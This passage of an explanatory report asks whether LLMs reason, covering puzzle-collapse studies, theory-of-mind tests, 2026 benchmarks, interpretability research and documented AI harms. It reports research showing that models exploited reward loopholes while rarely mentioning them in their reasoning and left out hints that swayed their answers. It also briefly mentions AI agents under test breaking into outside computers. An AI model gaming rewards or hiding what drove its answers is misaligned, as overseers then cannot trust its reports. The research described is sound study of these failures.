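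The results fell into three ranges of difficulty. On small puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium ones, the reasoning models did better. On large ones, every model's score fell to about zero, at around eight disks in the Tower of Hanoi. As the puzzles approached the size at which a model failed, the model wrote less reasoning, though it had plenty of tokens left. Models failed at about the same size even when the prompt included the solution procedure and they only had to follow it.

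Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning models don't develop general problem-solving abilities and may be facing fundamental barriers. They acknowledged that puzzles test only a narrow part of reasoning, but this caveat had little effect on the debate that followed. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) recount in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* that some readers took the study as proof that the models were stochastic parrots, while others dismissed it as badly designed.

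### What survived the objections

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply from the same month, credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing. Lawsen rightly objected, among other things, that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people, yet such puzzles had been set and the answers counted as failures. Shojaee and colleagues dropped these puzzles from a revised version of their paper, though they called them less suitable rather than impossible. They also pointed out that most models had already failed at three pairs, where a solution exists and takes only 11 moves.

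Lawsen's objection about output limits is weaker. At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for roughly 12 disks, and the scores had collapsed well before that. Lawsen acknowledged this and suggested that the models were stopping early to keep their answers short, since some had written that they would. That would explain an unfinished list of moves, but not an early illegal move. In the ten-disk puzzle, which takes 1,023 moves, the first wrong move usually came within the first 100. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reports a later test in which no answer reached the limit of 30,000 tokens, and also concludes that token limits were not the main cause of failure.

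Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, and nearly all the programs worked, though there were few trials. Shojaee and colleagues answered that such programs are probably in the training data. They compared the request to a maths student asking to use software in an integration exam, and cited the Chinese room to argue that a system can use tools well without understanding anything. Their point about training data is plausible for this program, which appears in many textbooks. But a model that has memorised the general procedure still knows how to solve the puzzle, so its failure to list 1,023 moves needs another explanation.

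Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time to keep each answer short, but the model still began to fail at around eight disks. The results got worse when two copies of the model worked on the puzzle together in a dialogue. The pair often made no illegal moves but went back and forth without finishing.

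When tested only on solvable River Crossing puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved ones with 100 pairs and a four-seat boat. With four seats, extra pairs add little difficulty, because one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others across a pair at a time, repeating the same round trip. The model had much more trouble with four or five pairs and a three-seat boat, where few sequences of moves work.

More importantly, Gemini 2.5 Pro had little difficulty with puzzles that used a two-seat boat, as Shojaee and colleagues' puzzle with three pairs did. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failure on that 11-move puzzle was good evidence that it lacked a method, because so short a solution leaves little room for accidental slips. But this was evidence about only one model, and Gemini, from the same year, didn't share the weakness.

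### Long puzzles and small slips

The Tower of Hanoi differs because its solutions are so long. The solver has to move all the smaller disks to the spare peg, move the largest disk, and then move the smaller ones back on top of it. If M(n) is the number of moves for n disks, then M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1. One disk takes 1 move, two take 3, three take 7, and n disks take 2^n − 1.

Suppose that a solver knows the procedure perfectly. It makes each move correctly with probability p, whatever happened before, and never repairs a mistake. Its chance of finishing is p multiplied by itself once for every move:

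P(n) = p^(2^n − 1)

| Disks | Moves | 99% accuracy per move | 99.9% | 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | almost 0 | 1.7% | 66% |
| 15 | 32,767 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 4% |

A solver that gets 99.9% of its moves right would complete a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which takes at least 1,023 moves, without an error in about 36% of attempts. With fifteen disks, the puzzle takes at least 32,767 moves, and the same method would succeed about once in 170 trillion attempts. A collapse in a model's score on larger puzzles therefore doesn't by itself show that the model lacks the method.

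*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same assumptions to calculate how long a task a model can finish with a given chance of success, s. If p is the model's accuracy per step, it can complete ln(s)/ln(p) steps. For a 50% chance of success, 99% accuracy per step allows 69 steps and 99.9% allows 693, so a gain of less than one percentage point makes the feasible task ten times as long.

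However, real models don't fit this calculation. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came at around move 40, which implies an error rate of roughly 2.5% per move. At that rate, a model would solve the five-disk puzzle less than half the time, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved it almost every time. It also got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but fewer than 50 with twelve. Errors evidently become more frequent as the puzzle grows, and anyone who attributes the failures to slips has to explain that increase.

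Sinha and colleagues looked for a reason with a task designed to require no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a list that paired common words with numbers, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Without written reasoning, even Qwen3-32B, the best model in this part of the study, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. When the researchers inserted wrong totals into the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes. This makes sense for a system that continues text, because text with many errors is likely to be followed by more errors.

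Reasoning models didn't show this effect, and they could carry out many more steps in one go. GPT-5 managed more than 2,100, and Claude 4 Sonnet 432. But the models that failed the Tower of Hanoi were also reasoning models, so something else must have made their errors more frequent.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, suggest that the trouble lies in the attention mechanism. In a long, repetitive task the model has to pick out a few relevant tokens from many that look alike. They assume that small inaccuracies in doing so build up over the length of the task, c, and cause a wrong token once they cross a threshold. Accuracy then depends on c, a noise rate r, and a number q that counts the directions in which an answer can plausibly go wrong. If q is 2, their formula reduces to

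accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(r × c^2))

With a noise rate of 0.0001, Raju and Netrapalli's formula predicts accuracy of 98% at length 50, 63% at 100, 22% at 200 and 6% at 400. Predicted accuracy stays high and then drops steeply, as accuracy did in the Apple study, although the same process produces the errors throughout. A steep fall therefore needn't mark the point where reasoning stops. Raju and Netrapalli compared their formula with the answers to about 200,000 prompts on eight tasks. It often fitted closely, but it was systematically off in some cases and failed completely in one. A formula with two adjustable numbers can fit many falling curves, so these results only modestly support their explanation.

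The most damaging result in *The Illusion of Thinking* is that the models did no better when they were given the solution procedure. Shojaee and colleagues argued that following a procedure should be much easier than inventing one, so the models must have trouble with logical steps. Sinha and colleagues argue that the models already knew the procedure, as their many correct opening moves suggest, so being told it again couldn't help. On this view the models failed at execution, and *LEAD* (2026) cites other recent work on long puzzles that supports this explanation. Both sides can accept the result, but they disagree about whether accurate execution is part of reasoning. In a person, we would usually consider it a separate skill.

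*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence that execution was the obstacle. The team used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without reasoning training, to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Their software broke the puzzle into single moves. For each one, it gave the model a strategy, the current position and the previous move, and prompted it for the next move and the resulting position. The software discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, and repeated the prompt until one answer had appeared three more times than any other.

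If each answer is right with probability p and competes with a single wrong alternative, the vote picks the right one with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^3)

If each answer is 99.9% accurate, voting leaves about one error in a billion moves and a 99.9% chance of completing the 20-disk puzzle. Without voting, the chance would be practically zero. The calculation assumes that separate answers go wrong independently. That wasn't quite true, since one move took 18 rounds of voting, but the system still made no errors.

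This result shows that an LLM can make each of the million decisions reliably enough to solve the puzzle when ordinary software keeps the process going. The model could not have finished the puzzle alone. The result also doesn't show that GPT-4.1 mini could have worked out the solution, because people gave it the strategy and chose how to divide the task.

### Familiar problems with a detail changed

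Memorised answers are a bigger worry with famous problems. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues turned a popular collection of primary-school maths problems into templates, so they could change the names and numbers but keep the logic. Scores varied between versions of the same question and fell when the numbers changed. Adding irrelevant details reduced accuracy more, by about 65% for the worst-affected model. For example, one problem about a boy picking kiwis over three days mentioned that five of them were smaller than average, and some models subtracted those five from the total.

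Marianna Nezhurina and colleagues used an even simpler question in *Alice in Wonderland* (2024): if Alice has three brothers and two sisters, how many sisters does her brother have? The answer is three, because Alice is his sister too, but most leading models of the time often got questions like this wrong. Højer cites both studies as evidence that LLMs violate logical consistency. They are good evidence that the models of 2024 lacked a dependable method for easy problems, but they can't establish a limit for LLMs in general, since later models were trained differently and write out more of their reasoning.

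Altered stories have caused a longer argument about theory of mind, the ability to keep track of what other people know and believe. In the standard test, someone puts an object in one place, and another person moves it while the first is away. A child who understands false beliefs will expect the first person to look in the old place. GPT-4 did well on published tests of this kind, but its training data may have contained them. According to Keller and Eisenmann, Michal Kosinski dealt with this by having an assistant who didn't know the study's purpose write 40 new stories. GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do.

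In 2023 Tomer Ullman changed the stories so that the characters no longer had false beliefs. In one original story, a person finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and assumes that it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, and GPT-3.5 still predicted that the person would be wrong about the contents. He concluded that the model probably didn't have theory of mind.

Zhiqiang Pi and colleagues found that adding an explicit sentence about seeing inside the bag removes many of these errors. They inferred that the models could represent beliefs but lacked a fact about transparent bags. A sceptic could object that the added sentence gives away part of the answer. Even so, the experiment shows how a model can fail a test of one ability because it lacks another.

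Newer models have done better, but they haven't ended the dispute. Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, report that GPT-4o and o1-mini pass many of the standard tests, but that small changes still easily disrupt their performance. More written reasoning doesn't reliably help. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that extra reasoning effort made no significant difference on the simpler theory-of-mind tests and worsened performance on the most complex ones.

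A study in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also shows how hard it has become to give a model an unfamiliar test. It asked five models to predict how ordinary people would answer a question about a story in which Alice leaves her violin in a blue container, and her sister moves it to a red one and then rearranges the containers. GPT-5 put 80–85% on the blue container, while the human figure was 59–71%. Roughly half of its written reasoning referred to published research, with remarks about what "studies show". If that reasoning reflects how it reached its answer, GPT-5 was partly recalling psychological research on false beliefs. People's answers also departed from the textbook answer, so researchers can't count such a departure as a machine's failure until they have tested people on the same altered story.

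A February 2026 survey by Song and colleagues sorts failures like these into those that arise from how LLMs work and affect many tasks, limitations in particular fields, and problems of robustness, where a model does well until someone makes a minor change. One example of the first kind is interference, in which earlier information disrupts a model's recall of a later update far more than it would a person's. The survey also lists many mistakes that people make too, such as giving too much weight to the first number they see. A survey of failures can't show how often models fail, and many of the studies it covers used models that developers have since replaced. Song and colleagues say they don't aim to settle whether LLMs reason as people do.

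### New problems and the results of 2026

Mathematics competitions are a natural source of unpublished problems, since the organisers write new ones each year. In 2025 LLMs reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. In 2026 they went well beyond that level.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small, game-like environments that come without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, found that people could solve every environment. When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.5% or less. By July Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.16%. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the foundation reported two scores for GPT-6 Astra from the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%.

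The difference comes from the software around the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this software the harness. It builds prompts for the model, passes the model's commands to tools, and keeps track of what has happened so far. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, so it is the one to use for comparisons. Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that included features OpenAI had designed for managing the text the model works from.

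Whether the higher score counts depends on the question. The lower score is the better guide to what Astra can do on its own. But people use notes and diagrams to solve long problems, and the reasoning is still considered theirs. By that comparison, help with remembering seems fair, whereas a ready-made strategy like the one in the million-move experiment would leave less for the model to work out. Even the standard score is far too high to be consistent with the claim that LLMs can only handle problems they have seen. Developers may have trained their models on similar games in the meantime, which would explain part of the rise, but people also get better at unfamiliar puzzles with practice.

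FrontierMath Tier 4 consists of research-level mathematics problems from the organisation Epoch AI. At its launch in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the 50 problems. Epoch later found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and in June 2026 it published a corrected version, with 43 problems in Tier 4. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on this version and then solved the one problem that no AI system had solved. The two sets differ, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable, but the corrections can't account for most of the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been unanswerable, a perfect solver would have scored 58%.

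On 6 October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by a model it has not made public. Many come with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. If Lean accepts a proof, the conclusion follows from the premises, regardless of how persuasive the text is. People still have to check that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims and that the result is new. OpenAI warns that the manuscripts without Lean proofs could contain errors, and outside mathematicians have had almost no time to examine them. To judge how reliable the model is, they would also need to know how many problems it tried and failed to solve.

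Even with those reservations, a new theorem with a proof that Lean accepts is hard to explain as recall. The model may have recombined techniques from the papers it was trained on, but mathematicians mostly do that too. If reasoning means reaching a conclusion by steps that support one another, the proof contains such steps. The model may still have reached the result differently than its written steps suggest, which is a question for research on its internal workings.

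### Whether reasoning comes in degrees

Some researchers who study the failures treat reasoning as something a model either has or lacks. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine puzzles. They again found high scores on easy versions and steep drops on harder ones, often of more than 50%. They argued that a model's performance should decline gradually if it has a genuine method and collapse if it relies on matching patterns.

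The paper's own account of the Tower of Hanoi undermines its test for genuine reasoning. It notes that if each move is right with probability p, the chance of solving the puzzle is p raised to the number of moves, so accuracy collapses sharply as the number of moves grows. A solver with a perfect method and a small error rate would therefore fail the test. The paper also defines the point of collapse as the place where accuracy falls most steeply, but any falling curve has such a place, even if its slope is gentle.

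It makes more sense to ask how well a model reasons, about what and for how long, than whether it reasons. Højer concludes that LLMs don't reason, but his measures of consistency fit this approach, and researchers could apply them to people too. A model might be very consistent in algebra and much less so in stories about people's beliefs.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated about one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model that struggled with eight disks. By May 2026, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours, though METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Many of the tasks involve writing software, where a model can run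 its code and fix its errors, so a long time horizon doesn't guarantee that the model could write out 1,023 moves without a mistake.

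## What researchers find inside the models

Researchers can't tell from a model's written steps alone how it found its answer, so they also study its internal calculation. Keller and Eisenmann explain what remains unknown by using three questions that the neuroscientist David Marr posed about any system that processes information: what problem it solves, by what procedure, and in what physical material. Engineers chose an LLM's training objective and know what hardware it runs on, but they don't know its procedure, because training produced it and nobody designed it. However, anyone who has the parameters can record every number in the calculation and change any of them, which no one can do with a living brain.

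### Reading a model's activity and changing it

At each layer, the model computes a vector for every token it has read. A probe is a small separate program that predicts some fact from those vectors. To build one, researchers run the model on many texts for which they already know the fact, record the vectors at one layer, and train the probe to predict the fact from them. They then test it on new texts.

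The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number in the vector by a weight and adds up the results. If the vector is (2, −1, 3) and the weights are (1, 2, 1), the score is 2 − 2 + 3 = 3. A positive score might mean that the text is in French.

A successful probe shows that the information is present in the model, but the model may not use it. You can tell roughly how fast a car is going from the noise of its engine, but muffling the engine wouldn't slow the car. A powerful probe might also compute the fact itself instead of reading it from the model, so researchers often check that the probe does badly on an untrained model.

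An intervention tests whether the model uses the information. Researchers run the model twice on the same text, change its internal activity partway through the second run, and compare the outputs. If replacing the pattern for French with the one for Spanish changes the answer to match, the model was using that pattern. Any large disturbance can alter an output, so a good experiment also includes random changes of the same size.

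### A game board inside a text predictor

Kenneth Li and colleagues used both methods in *Emergent World Representations* (2023). They studied the board game Othello, in which players trap lines of their opponent's discs and turn them to their own colour. One move can change discs in several directions. The researchers trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves, without giving it a board or the rules. After training on 20 million computer-generated games, it proposed an illegal move about 0.01% of the time. Memorised games can't explain this, because the model did almost as well when the researchers excluded all games with one of the four possible opening moves from its training and then tested it on those games.

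Li and colleagues trained probes to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. Their best probes were wrong about 1.7% of the time, compared with 26% on an untrained model. Linear probes did much worse, but later in 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues found that they worked well when trained to label pieces as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. The model had represented the board from the point of view of the player about to move.

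Li and colleagues intervened by changing the model's internal activity until the probe read one disc as the opposite colour. The model then mostly predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, even when no real game could reach that position. This is strong evidence that Othello-GPT uses an internal representation of the board to choose its moves. On the model-based account, it therefore understands something about Othello, though a game with a few exact rules is much easier to represent than the world people write about.

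### Good predictions without the underlying law

Accurate prediction doesn't always require such a representation. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a model of the same general type on the paths of planets in simulated solar systems. It became very good at predicting where a planet would go next. Newton explained such paths with one law, in which the force between two bodies depends on their masses, m₁ and m₂, and the distance r between them:

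F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

In Newton's law of gravitation, the constant G is the same everywhere, and doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter. Vafa and colleagues tested whether the model had learned anything like this by training it a little further to output the forces on planets, then having another program search for the formula that best fitted its answers. The formula looked nothing like Newton's. It also changed when they used a different sample of solar systems, so the model had not learned any single law.

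The astronomer Johannes Kepler predicted orbits accurately before Newton discovered the law of gravity, and nobody doubts that Kepler was thinking. Likewise, the model could still have some understanding of orbits, but the experiment shows that researchers can't infer which understanding a model has from the quality of its predictions.

The same study also qualifies the Othello result. When Vafa and colleagues gave Othello models new tasks, the models tended to treat two boards alike if they allowed the same next moves, even when the discs differed. Both findings can be true, because a model may use its internal board to pick legal moves but not use all of it for other tasks.

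In a 2024 study, Vafa and colleagues trained a model on taxi routes through Manhattan, and it gave valid directions almost every time. But the street map implied by its answers contained streets that don't and couldn't exist. These errors had a practical effect. When the researchers closed 1% of the streets, the model's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to about 67%.

### From Dallas to Austin

Small models trained on games or orbits are easier to study than a commercial chatbot. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes Claude, examined Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked it to complete "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". It might have reached this in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it might have learned to associate "Dallas" and "capital" directly with "Austin".

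Single numbers inside an LLM are hard to interpret because each one plays a part in many unrelated concepts. Lindsey and colleagues therefore approximated the model's calculation using units called features, most of which respond to one recognisable thing, and worked out how strongly each feature contributed to later ones. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, while features for "capital" activated others that favoured naming a capital city. Both the Texas features and the capital-city features then activated features that favoured the word "Austin". The Dallas features also contributed directly to "Austin", so the model used a shortcut alongside the route through Texas.

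That diagram describes the stand-in, so the researchers checked it by intervening on Claude itself. When they suppressed the Texas features and inserted features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". With features for the Byzantine Empire, it answered "Constantinople". A model that had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin wouldn't have changed its answer, since the sentence still contained "Dallas".

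This study's weakness is its selection of examples. Lindsey and colleagues reported that their method satisfactorily explained only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### The "global workspace" in Claude

Anthropic researchers have since tested silent steps like the one through Texas on many more questions. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues claimed in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that Claude has a small set of internal representations that it can put into words, hold on to when instructed, and use in silent reasoning. Most of its processing happens outside this set.

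Gurnee and colleagues borrowed the idea from global workspace theory, which holds that the human brain runs many specialised processes at once without our awareness. Under the theory, information becomes available for speech and deliberate thought when it enters a workspace that all these processes can read. They took no position on whether Claude has subjective experience.

To find these representations, the researchers looked for patterns of activity that make the model more likely to write a given token, either next or later on. If h is the vector at a middle layer and h_final is the vector at the last layer, the derivative ∂h_final/∂h measures how much a tiny change in h would change h_final. The researchers averaged this derivative over 1,000 prompts to capture what a pattern generally disposes the model to say, rather than its role in one sentence. They could then use the average to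 turn the activity at any layer into a ranked list of words. They called the method the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical term for such a table of derivatives, and the patterns it finds the J-space.

When researchers gave Claude the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, though the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. The researchers then swapped the strengths of the spider and ant patterns, leaving the rest of the activity unchanged. For example, three units of "spider" and none of "ant" would become none of "spider" and three of "ant". Claude's answer changed from 8 to 6.

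Across 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the matching answer in 70% of trials with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% with the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the unspoken step, such as the animal, took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer, such as the number. This is evidence that the ant pattern doesn't already contain a trace of "6", because if it did, both swaps should work at the same depth.

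Researchers also used the lens to find evidence of planning. After the line "The soldier marched into the night", Claude had "fight" in its J-space before it began the second line, which it ended with "the coming fight". When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", Claude ended the line with "the morning light", so the planned rhyme had also influenced the word before it.

One of the experiments shows how misleading a probe can be by itself. The researchers built probes for the unspoken step in 90 questions and split each probe's pattern into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for only about 10–15% of the pattern's variation, but swapping it changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28% of trials, and in only 6% when the researchers held the J-space part fixed. Most of what the probes read therefore had little direct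 influence on the answer.

In the second, Claude read passages in various languages, and the name of the language appeared in the J-space whatever the task. When researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" there, Claude named the language as French and gave "Bonjour" as its word for hello, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. So only some of the tasks depended on the language name in the J-space.

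The researchers also suppressed the ten strongest J-space patterns at each token, leaving alone those for words Claude was about to write. In the most severe version, accuracy fell almost to zero on two-step questions but barely dropped on multiple-choice questions and on judging whether a text was positive or negative. This looks like a division between reasoning and routine processing, though Gurnee and colleagues can't yet predict which tasks will need the J-space.

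### How outsiders judged the workspace claim

Anthropic invited comments from outside researchers and published them with the paper. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and colleagues (2026) welcomed the result, which was inspired by a theory that Dehaene and Naccache had helped to develop. They also pointed out large differences from the brain. Activity in the brain's workspace sustains itself through loops, whereas an LLM passes information through its layers once per token. The J-space also holds about 25 active patterns at a time, compared with three or four items in most estimates of human working memory, although many of the 25 overlap in meaning.

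In the same commentary, Patrick Butlin and three co-authors found strong evidence that some of Claude's representations are especially accessible for reasoning and report. They were less sure that these representations form one unified workspace, since different ones might become accessible through unrelated mechanisms.

Neel Nanda, who leads a research team at Google DeepMind, tried the method on Qwen 3.6 27B, whose parameters are public. This was a valuable check because outsiders can't inspect Claude's. In his commentary, Nanda reports that he reproduced the core findings, though some effects were weaker. The poetry and arithmetic experiments failed, perhaps because Qwen is less capable or because his team made mistakes. On two-step questions, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the unspoken step, so those trials are poor evidence that Qwen took two steps. Nanda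 was still persuaded that LLMs have a kind of working memory for intermediate results, but he had no strong opinion on whether to call it a global workspace.

Erik Hoel was much more critical. In The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall*, he argued that global workspace theory, in its minimal form, is a theory of what a system can report, and that such a theory is scientifically trivial. According to AXRLab's *Anthropic's global workvibes theory*, he also objected that an older, simpler technique, the logit lens, already finds much of the same structure. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this overlap.

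Hoel's objections count against treating the J-space as evidence of consciousness, but they weaken the claim about reasoning less. A method that looks for what a model is disposed to say will naturally find patterns that affect what it reports. But the same patterns also carry the unspoken steps of a calculation, and swapping them changes the result in the right way, neither of which the method guaranteed.

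### Whether a model can say how it got its answer

Even if Claude can report some of its internal states, the 2025 study by Lindsey and colleagues gives a reason to doubt that it can explain its own reasoning. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one route through the network estimated the size of the sum and another worked out its last digit. If the estimate narrows the sum to between 88 and 97, say, and the last digit is 5, the answer must be 95. When asked how it had done the sum, Claude described the method taught in schools, in which you add 6 and 9, carry the 1 and add the tens. It had presumably learned this explanation from human text and the method it actually used from practice at getting sums right.

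People also give false accounts of themselves, and Dehaene and colleagues mention choice blindness as an example. In the best-known experiment, the experimenters asked people to pick the more attractive of two faces, then secretly handed them the other photograph. Many didn't notice and gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. So a false explanation is poor evidence that a system doesn't reason, though it is a good reason not to rely on the system's explanations.

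A model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, can leave out something that influenced the answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested for this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the chain of thought mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

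Chen and colleagues also trained models on tasks with a loophole that earned the reward without a proper solution. The models learned to exploit it on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the six tasks they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

Iván Arcuschin and colleagues got far lower figures without planting hints, in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025). They asked paired questions, such as whether one river is longer than another and then the reverse, and looked for pairs to which a model systematically answered yes both times or no both times, with a plausible argument for each answer. They found this in 13% of pairs for GPT-4o mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its reasoning mode.

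Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a failure rate of 75% in one study and 0.04% in the other. Chen and colleagues counted only answers that a hint had changed, while Arcuschin and colleagues counted contradictions among ordinary questions, most of which contained nothing to prompt a contradiction. Neither study measured how often chains of thought in general leave out something important. Developers have also replaced these models since 2025.

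Chains of thought are probably more reliable when a model can't solve the problem without them. A model can follow a professor's hint without writing out its reasoning, but a long calculation may need more steps than it can do without writing them down. Gurnee and colleagues found that suppressing the J-space harmed Claude's performance on school maths problems much less when it could write out its working, which suggests that Claude relied partly on the written steps. Nanda expects this advantage to shrink as larger models become able to do more computation between tokens.

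Looking inside a model can sometimes reveal what its text leaves out. For instance, when Claude read fabricated search results, words such as "fake" and "injection" appeared in its J-space whether or not its answer mentioned any suspicion.

### What internal structure can prove

None of this evidence would have changed the mind of Searle, who held that a program can't produce understanding however closely its steps match those of a brain. At the other extreme, someone who accepts the ability-based account doesn't need internal evidence to say that a model understands. They would use it mainly to predict failures. For example, a user who saw the impossible streets in the taxi model's map might have predicted that the model would struggle with road closures.

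The findings matter more to the stochastic parrot argument, which included the claim that a language model has no model of the world. Othello-GPT learned a model of a very small world from lists of moves alone. That doesn't show how a model's words could refer to particular things outside the text, which Bender and Koller also required. Planning a rhyme doesn't amount to communicative intent either, since choosing a word in advance is different from wanting a reader to understand something.

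Conceptual role semantics requires certain relations between internal states, and Gurnee and colleagues also tested something close to these. They replaced Claude's internal pattern for France with the one for China while it answered questions about the capital, the language and the continent, and Claude gave China's answer each time. However, the standard swap succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials with countries, animals, months and numbers. It worked best for countries and worst for number words. These results support the view that Claude has some concepts in this sense, but how many is uncertain.

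The France experiment also counts against the suggestion by Gottlieb and colleagues that LLMs probably think only by association. The direct link from Dallas to Austin does look like an association, but association alone makes it harder to explain why the same "France" pattern leads to the capital when the question asks for the capital and to the language when it asks for the language. A defender could answer that the question and the country jointly trigger the reply, but at some point such a flexible association becomes difficult to distinguish from following a rule.

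The Jacobian lens can't show whether Claude has the sentence-like representations that Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's theory of inference requires, because it produces a list. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" may all be active at once, but the list doesn't reveal whether the model has combined them into the thought that spiders have eight legs.

The definition of thinking at the start of this report doesn't require a sentence-like structure. Claude meets that definition when it answers the question about the spider, because changing its representation of the animal changes the number of legs in its answer.

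## Harms already documented, and whether they depend on thinking

AI systems already harm people, and for most of the documented harms it makes little difference whether the systems think. A harm doesn't depend on thinking if we can fully explain it without crediting the software with reasoning or planning. Such an explanation is easy to give for a biased hiring program or a faked video, but harder for the events of summer 2026, when AI agents under test broke into the computers of outside organisations.

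### Harm by people who use AI

A program needs almost no intelligence to discriminate against job applicants. To reject them by age, it only has to compare a date of birth with a cutoff. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup agreed to pay $365,000 to settle an age discrimination lawsuit from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. The commission alleged that the company's recruitment software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, including more than 200 qualified applicants.

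Language models can be biased without anyone writing a biased rule. Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan tested three of them in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024). They took more than 500 CVs, added names that Americans associate with Black or white men or women, and had the models compare the CVs with job descriptions. The models significantly favoured white-associated names in 85.1% of the tests and women's names in only 11.1%. The most likely explanation is that the models learned associations between names and jobs from human text, and such associations are enough to produce the bias. The study doesn't measure how many employers rely on such models.

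The intentions behind sexual deepfakes and fraud clearly belong to people. In 2023, schoolchildren in the Spanish town of Almendralejo used an app to turn ordinary photographs of girls they knew into fake nude pictures. A youth court later gave 15 of the schoolchildren a year's probation. In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup joined a video call with fakes that looked and sounded like senior colleagues, and transferred about $25 million to the criminals behind them.

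In both cases the software only had to produce a convincing likeness, but greater ability would make such harms worse. An LLM that can keep up a conversation with a victim does work that a fraudster once had to do personally, so one criminal can deceive more people at once.

### Why incident counts don't measure how common harm is

Totals for AI incidents usually come from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases drawn mainly from news reports. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 233 incidents in it for 2024, 56.4% more than in 2023. The increase could reflect more news coverage as well as more harm.

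However, the number of reports, R, depends on two things, the number of harmful events, N, and the share of them that somebody reports, q:

R = N × q

Suppose 1,000 harmful events happen in one year and 10% reach the database, which makes 100 reports. The next year only 800 happen, but journalists have become more interested in AI and 25% reach the database. Reports double to 200, although harmful events fell by a fifth. We can observe the number of reports (R), but we usually cannot find the number of events (N) or the share reported (q) separately.

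The share of harms recorded also differs by kind, so the database can't show which kind is most common either. A company that loses $25 million will probably notice, but a rejected job applicant may never learn that software made the decision, and a girl whose classmates pass around a fake picture of her may tell nobody. A single entry can also stand for one absurd chatbot answer or thousands of victims.

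### Companions that hurt their users

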